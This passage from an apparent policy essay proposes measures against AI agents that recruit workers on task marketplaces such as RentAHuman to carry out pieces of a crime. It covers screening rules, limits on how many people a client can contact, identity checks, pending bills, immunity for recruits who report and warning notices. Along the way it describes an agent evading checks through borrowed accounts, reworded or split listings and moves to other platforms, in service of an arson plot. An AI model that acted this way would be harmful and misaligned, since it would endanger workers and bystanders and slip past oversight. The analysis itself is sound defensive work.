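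The owner of the storage company would not be guilty of this offence, since he bypassed nothing, and neither would someone who downloaded a model with no safeguards to bypass. AISI's exercise, in which government researchers switched off the filters, shows why the offence would need an exception for legitimate testing. Requiring an intention to commit or help with a crime would protect most researchers, but it would also limit what the offence adds, because a person with that intention will often commit another offence soon afterwards.

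### What task marketplaces could do

A marketplace can see all of an agent's listings on its site, while each worker sees only one. Amazon Mechanical Turk, where clients pay people for small online tasks, forbids illegal, harmful or fraudulent uses in its *Acceptable Use Policy*. A rule like this gives the company a reason to close an account, but it won't stop a dishonest client unless somebody checks the listings.

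Mehta and Deshkumar found that simple screening rules could flag about one in six listings on RentAHuman. They warn that a careful client could evade the rules by rewording a request, keeping the conversation on the site or splitting a job into several smaller ones. They recommend limits on how quickly an account can post, human approval for risky listings, and labels that tell workers whether a program posted the job. They also say the software that connects agents to marketplaces should require a person's approval before an agent posts a high-risk job.

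Limits on how many people a client can contact would work well alongside penalties. If a client may contact only 20 new people a day, reaching 500 takes 25 days and reaching 2,000 takes 100. The delay gives recruits time to talk and the site time to notice the recruiting. An agent could try to avoid the limit by opening more accounts, and one client on RentAHuman was already offering $12 to $15 for each new email account, with up to 100 places. The limit should therefore apply to each verified person or payment card rather than to each account.

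Identity checks would give the agent a reason to recruit more people like Gita, who lent it her account. That is a real weakness, but the agent would have to find each of these people in addition to its other recruits. On the earlier figures, needing six recruits instead of five cuts its chance of avoiding a report from 14% to 9%. The police could also question whoever lent the account.

RentAHuman tells clients to check whether a worker's profile is verified, but its home page mentions no similar check on clients. Checking clients matters more for preventing crime, and it would exclude fewer people who need the work. JURIST's commentator, a lawyer in Iran, tried to register as a worker and learned that paid tasks were not available in his country. The site cited no law. If marketplaces had to check every worker, many would probably use crude filters like this country restriction.

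Marketplaces already know how to check the person who pays, but checking the AI agent is harder. PYMNTS's *Sen. Mark Warner Plans Bill to Regulate AI Agents* (2026) quotes an assessment that systems for verifying an agent's identity and permissions do not yet exist at scale.

A determined planner could move from a strict marketplace to a lax one, or to a messaging app such as Telegram, which Wagner's recruiters used. Mehta and Deshkumar cite research showing that anonymous online markets kept reappearing after the authorities shut them down. But a planner who leaves a large site loses access to its workers, ratings and payment system, and people may be more suspicious of a stranger's message on Telegram than of an ordinary-looking listing.

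### Bills that come close

A limited search found no law or bill from 2025 or 2026 that adopts any of these measures for people hired by AI agents. The closest is the AI AGENT Act, a discussion draft that Senator Mark Warner of Virginia released on 29 June 2026. CBS News' *Consumers need protection from AI agents, lawmaker says* (2026) reports that the draft would create a federal registry of trusted agents.

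Goodman (2026) explains in *Senator Warner Makes a First Foray into Agentic AI Regulation* that the draft is about protecting consumers. An agent would have to act in the interests of the consumer who uses it, and online platforms with at least 50 million American customers would have to let outside agents in. RentAHuman has fewer than a million profiles, so the platform rule would probably not apply to it. More importantly, a duty of loyalty to the user would not protect workers. The agent in the warehouse case was, in a sense, serving the storage company's interests by trying to win the contract.

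The Stealth Bot Prohibition Act, a bipartisan federal bill introduced in July 2026, would require AI web crawlers (programs that collect material from websites) to disclose their identity and purpose, according to MediaPost's *Bipartisan Bill Targets AI Stealth Bots* (2026). The bill does not cover programs that hire people, but a similar rule for job listings would give workers information they now lack.

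*California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) describes SB 947, a California bill that would forbid employers to rely solely on an automated system when they discipline or dismiss someone. In mid-September it was awaiting the governor's decision. It could help Cara if software tried to dismiss her for ignoring a suspicious task, but it would not stop the task from reaching her.

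### Immunity and warnings

People who have already accepted a job can expose a plan better than people who only received an offer, because they may know a time and a place. But they also have the most to fear from the police. If each of five recruits has a 1% chance of changing his mind and reporting the plan, the chance that all five keep quiet is 95%. If a promise of immunity raises each recruit's chance of reporting to 5%, the chance of silence falls to 77%.

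Section 71 of the Serious Organised Crime and Police Act 2005 already lets English prosecutors promise immunity in writing to an offender who helps an investigation. But they decide case by case, and a courier who has just smelled petrol in a parcel will not know the power exists. A published rule would help him more. It could protect anyone who reports before the harm happens, hands over all the messages and has not injured anybody. Unlike the federal sentence reduction for informers, it should not require people to help investigate or prosecute someone else.

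Competition authorities use a similar incentive against companies that secretly fix prices. The first company to confess can escape prosecution or a fine, so each one worries that another will confess first. People recruited by an AI may not know about each other, and if so, they have no reason to hurry to confess first. The offer should therefore cover everyone who reports early enough to help, not just the first.

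Immunity would benefit some guilty people. A recruit might take the money, lose his nerve, report the plot before lighting the fire and go free, which seems acceptable if it saves the guard's life. Immunity would be much harder to justify for someone who reports after lighting the fire, though a judge should reduce his sentence if his call gave the guard time to get out. Prosecutors would also have to watch for people who invent a plot to get immunity for something else, and could use the agent's messages to help check their claims.

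Warnings are the cheapest measure and the only one aimed directly at people like Ana. A general campaign would reach her months before or after the job, if at all. A marketplace could show her a notice when she opens a listing that asks for pictures of locks or cameras, with a button for reporting it. The notice would give her a reason to think about the risk, and it would be fair because she could still take the job if there was an innocent explanation.

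If the notice appeared on every listing, people would soon stop reading it. A planner would also learn which words trigger the notice and avoid them, and a prosecutor might later cite it against a worker who had only scrolled past it. Marketplaces could test such notices by showing them on a random half of the qualifying listings and counting how many people apply and how many press the button.
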